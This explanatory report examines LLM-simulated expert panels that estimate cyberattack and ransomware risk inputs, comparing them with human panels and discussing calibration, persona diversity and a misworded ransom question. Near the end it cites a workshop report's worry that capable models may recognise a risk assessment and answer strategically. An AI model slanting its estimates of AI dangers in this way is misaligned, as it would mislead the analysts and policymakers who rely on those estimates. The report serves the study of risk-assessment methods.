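The panels' success is weak evidence that they can estimate breach probabilities. To estimate one agent's score on Cybench, a panel could look at 19 other agents' scores on the same puzzles. An analyst estimating the chance that a ransomware crew gets past a particular firewall has no such record for similar crews. The puzzles also stay the same, whereas defenders change their controls and attackers respond. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent in the briefing, and predicting the success of next year's attackers requires the same kind of extrapolation.

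Lorenz and Fritz accept that such tests can disqualify an estimator but can't prove that it is accurate on quantities nobody can observe.

#### Ranges that are too narrow

The simulated experts' ranges contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. The simulated experts gave no confidence level for these ranges, so it is hard to say how overconfident they were.

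In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. The ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. People are overconfident too, but even in the worst results O'Hagan reviewed, their 95% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason made no consistent difference. In a small additional test, access to web search made the estimates worse overall.

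Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They took some questions with known answers and divided each error by the width of the model's stated range. They found the multiple of the width that would have covered 95% of the errors and applied it to the remaining questions. If the multiple is 1.5, an estimate of 20% with a range of 15% to 25% becomes 5% to 35%. This works only if the questions with known answers resemble the others. Analysts who want to correct ranges for breach probabilities therefore face the same shortage of suitable questions as those who use Cooke's weights.

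#### Forecasts by newer models

Newer AI systems have become very good at forecasting events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the team that runs this forecasting test, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating their results. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

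These results make it more plausible that a language model could judge attacks well, but they concern events that either happen or don't by a certain date. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says it is unclear how far forecasting skill extends to less traditional questions, such as conditional ones. Security games depend on conditional questions, since every penetration probability assumes a particular attack against a particular defence.

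### Comparisons with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also put the questions from the two-panel malware study to their simulated experts. GPT-5.1's panel differed from human Panel A by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth, so the agreement with Panel A is not evidence of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from Panel A and tended to give higher estimates.

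Both models' estimates for the 123-minute puzzle were well above those of the two human panels, at 51% to 61% compared with 39% and 30%. The models may have given too much weight to the solving time of this puzzle, which some human experts considered more tedious than difficult.

Murray and colleagues ran their own simulated panel alongside the nine human experts in the ransomware study. The panel consisted of five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. At the food factory, raising both estimates for attack 5 by 6% would not change the recommended defence, but raising them by 15% would.

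For quantities, such as the number of crews or the damage per attack, the simulated panel's estimates were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. If the number of crews, the attempts per crew and the damage per attack were each half the human estimate, the total damage would be one eighth of the human figure. The simulated panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'.

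Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated panel may have underestimated the total risk. An analyst can't correct for this by raising every simulated quantity, because other models err in other directions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study, their panels gave these median estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest task.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
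|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crews | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives about 8,400 attacks a year with GPT-5.1 and 157,500 with Claude Opus 4.1, nearly 19 times as many. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap, since both include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

The simulated panel in the original study also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a harder task, which contradicts the question's premise that the AI model could do all the easier tasks as well. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack, or may have judged difficulty more accurately than the official ranking. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates for each harder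 task.

Narrow ranges caused another odd result in two scenarios that had no human panel, where the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 reduced the total risk. One reason they gave was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean. In the earlier PERT example, with a best guess of $200k and a mean of $475k, narrowing the range to between $100k and $300k would lower the mean to $200k. A simulated expert could therefore reduce the estimated damage without predicting that attacks would do less.

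### The ransom question

One input in the ransomware study was the size of the ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550k on average. The quantity to estimate was worded as the mean ransom across all successful attacks. Taken literally, that includes victims who pay nothing, so the baseline would be 30% of $550k, or $165k. The study's designers meant the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered accordingly.

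In each of the two simulated panels, four of the five personas started from $165k. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to say that the amount was conditional on payment. The table gives the median first-round estimates, in thousands of dollars, for AI models that can solve only the easiest task and for those that can solve all the tasks.

| Panel | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
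| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, new wording | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, new wording | 575 | 1,000 |

The new wording fixed the misunderstanding, and every persona's estimate for the easiest task was within 6% of $550k. However, Claude Opus 4.1's estimates still rose faster than the human ones as the tasks got harder.

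The second round made the misunderstanding worse. One Claude Opus 4.1 persona started from $550k and estimated $575k. The mediator then reported a mean of $254k and noted that one expert was much higher. The persona cut its estimate to $275k, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

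Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning traces that the models produce before answering. Claude Opus 4.1's written reasons did not mention the choice between $165k and $550k, so an analyst who read only those would have missed it.

In a security game, this confusion could change the attacker's best reply. Suppose an attempt costs $10k and succeeds 10% of the time. If 30% of victims pay $550k, the average ransom per attempt is $16.5k, so the attack is worth making. The average ransom across all victims, including those who don't pay, is $165k. If the panel supplies that figure and the modeller mistakes it for the average among those who pay, the modeller will multiply by 30% again. The average ransom per attempt then falls to just under $5k, less than the cost of an attempt, and the game predicts no attack.

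### Five personas are not five experts

Averaging helps when experts make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact formula for this:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 80% for an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from the mean of 70%, so the average squared distance from the mean is 0.01. Subtracting this from 0.10 gives 0.09, the squared error of the mean forecast. If both had said 70%, averaging their forecasts would not have reduced the error.

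In the repeated ransomware study, estimates varied less between personas than between models. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the personas differed by 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. An analyst who saw five answers within half a point of one another could easily mistake this for strong agreement among experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from differences between models.

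The job descriptions also matter little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts with five identical superforecasters in the malware study, the estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

A persona told to disagree may add more than one told to be a subject expert. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured how often three personas on one model made the same mistakes when checking facts. An advocate's errors correlated at 0.86 with a subject expert's but at 0.52 with a sceptic's, and the latter figure fell to 0.29 on one set of questions.

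Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro gives a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates the models' shared bias, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two people who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without being biased.

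If the errors in five breach estimates did have a correlation of 0.77, averaging them would be about as good as averaging 1.2 independent estimates. In general, n equally good estimates whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, five estimates are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones.

An analyst can choose models partly for how their forecasts differ. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions about real events. The best team used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 hurt this team most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models, even though it was only the third most accurate on its own. But adding models just for variety can make a team less accurate. In the contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 AI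 forecasters did 12 points worse than the professionals, while a team of the ten best almost matched them.

Seed questions can help choose the models and set their weights, though weighting cannot correct an error that all the models share. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* recommends scoring each model separately by subject, so that a model that is good on malware but poor on ransoms gets weight only on malware.

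### Hopes and doubts among risk modellers

Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model risks from AI. Some participants were wary of simulated experts because the method is new and has little evidence behind it. Participants also expressed a strong desire to test it because suitable human experts are scarce. They found it promising that the simulated experts' estimates correlated highly with human estimates and known answers.

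The report's main objection is that nobody has shown the estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. Human panels can't settle this because they disagree with one another. The report also warns that a model's estimates reflect its training data, which may be biased or open to manipulation. This seems a serious problem for security, because much of a simulated expert's information about attacks probably comes from published accounts, which have gaps.

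Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity when language models estimate the dangers of language models. More capable models may recognise that they are part of a risk assessment, and their answers could become biased or even strategic. This matters much more for estimating how much AI helps a ransomware crew than for estimating how often a guard notices an intruder.

Even accurate estimates might not persuade policymakers, who may trust human experts more. The report therefore suggests combining simulated experts with human oversight. Murray and colleagues did this by having one cyber security expert check all the simulated estimates of AI's effects for implausible values. This can catch large errors, but a reviewer who sees the model's estimate before making their own may anchor on it.

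The simulated panel may work better before the human one, as a rehearsal. For about $11, an analyst could have learned that the ransom question could be read in two ways before nine experts spent weeks on the questionnaire. The analyst could also run the simulated estimates through the game to see which inputs change the recommended defence, and ask the human experts about those first, without showing them the simulated answers. A rehearsal with one model could miss an important input, so the analyst should use several and also try values well outside the ranges they give.
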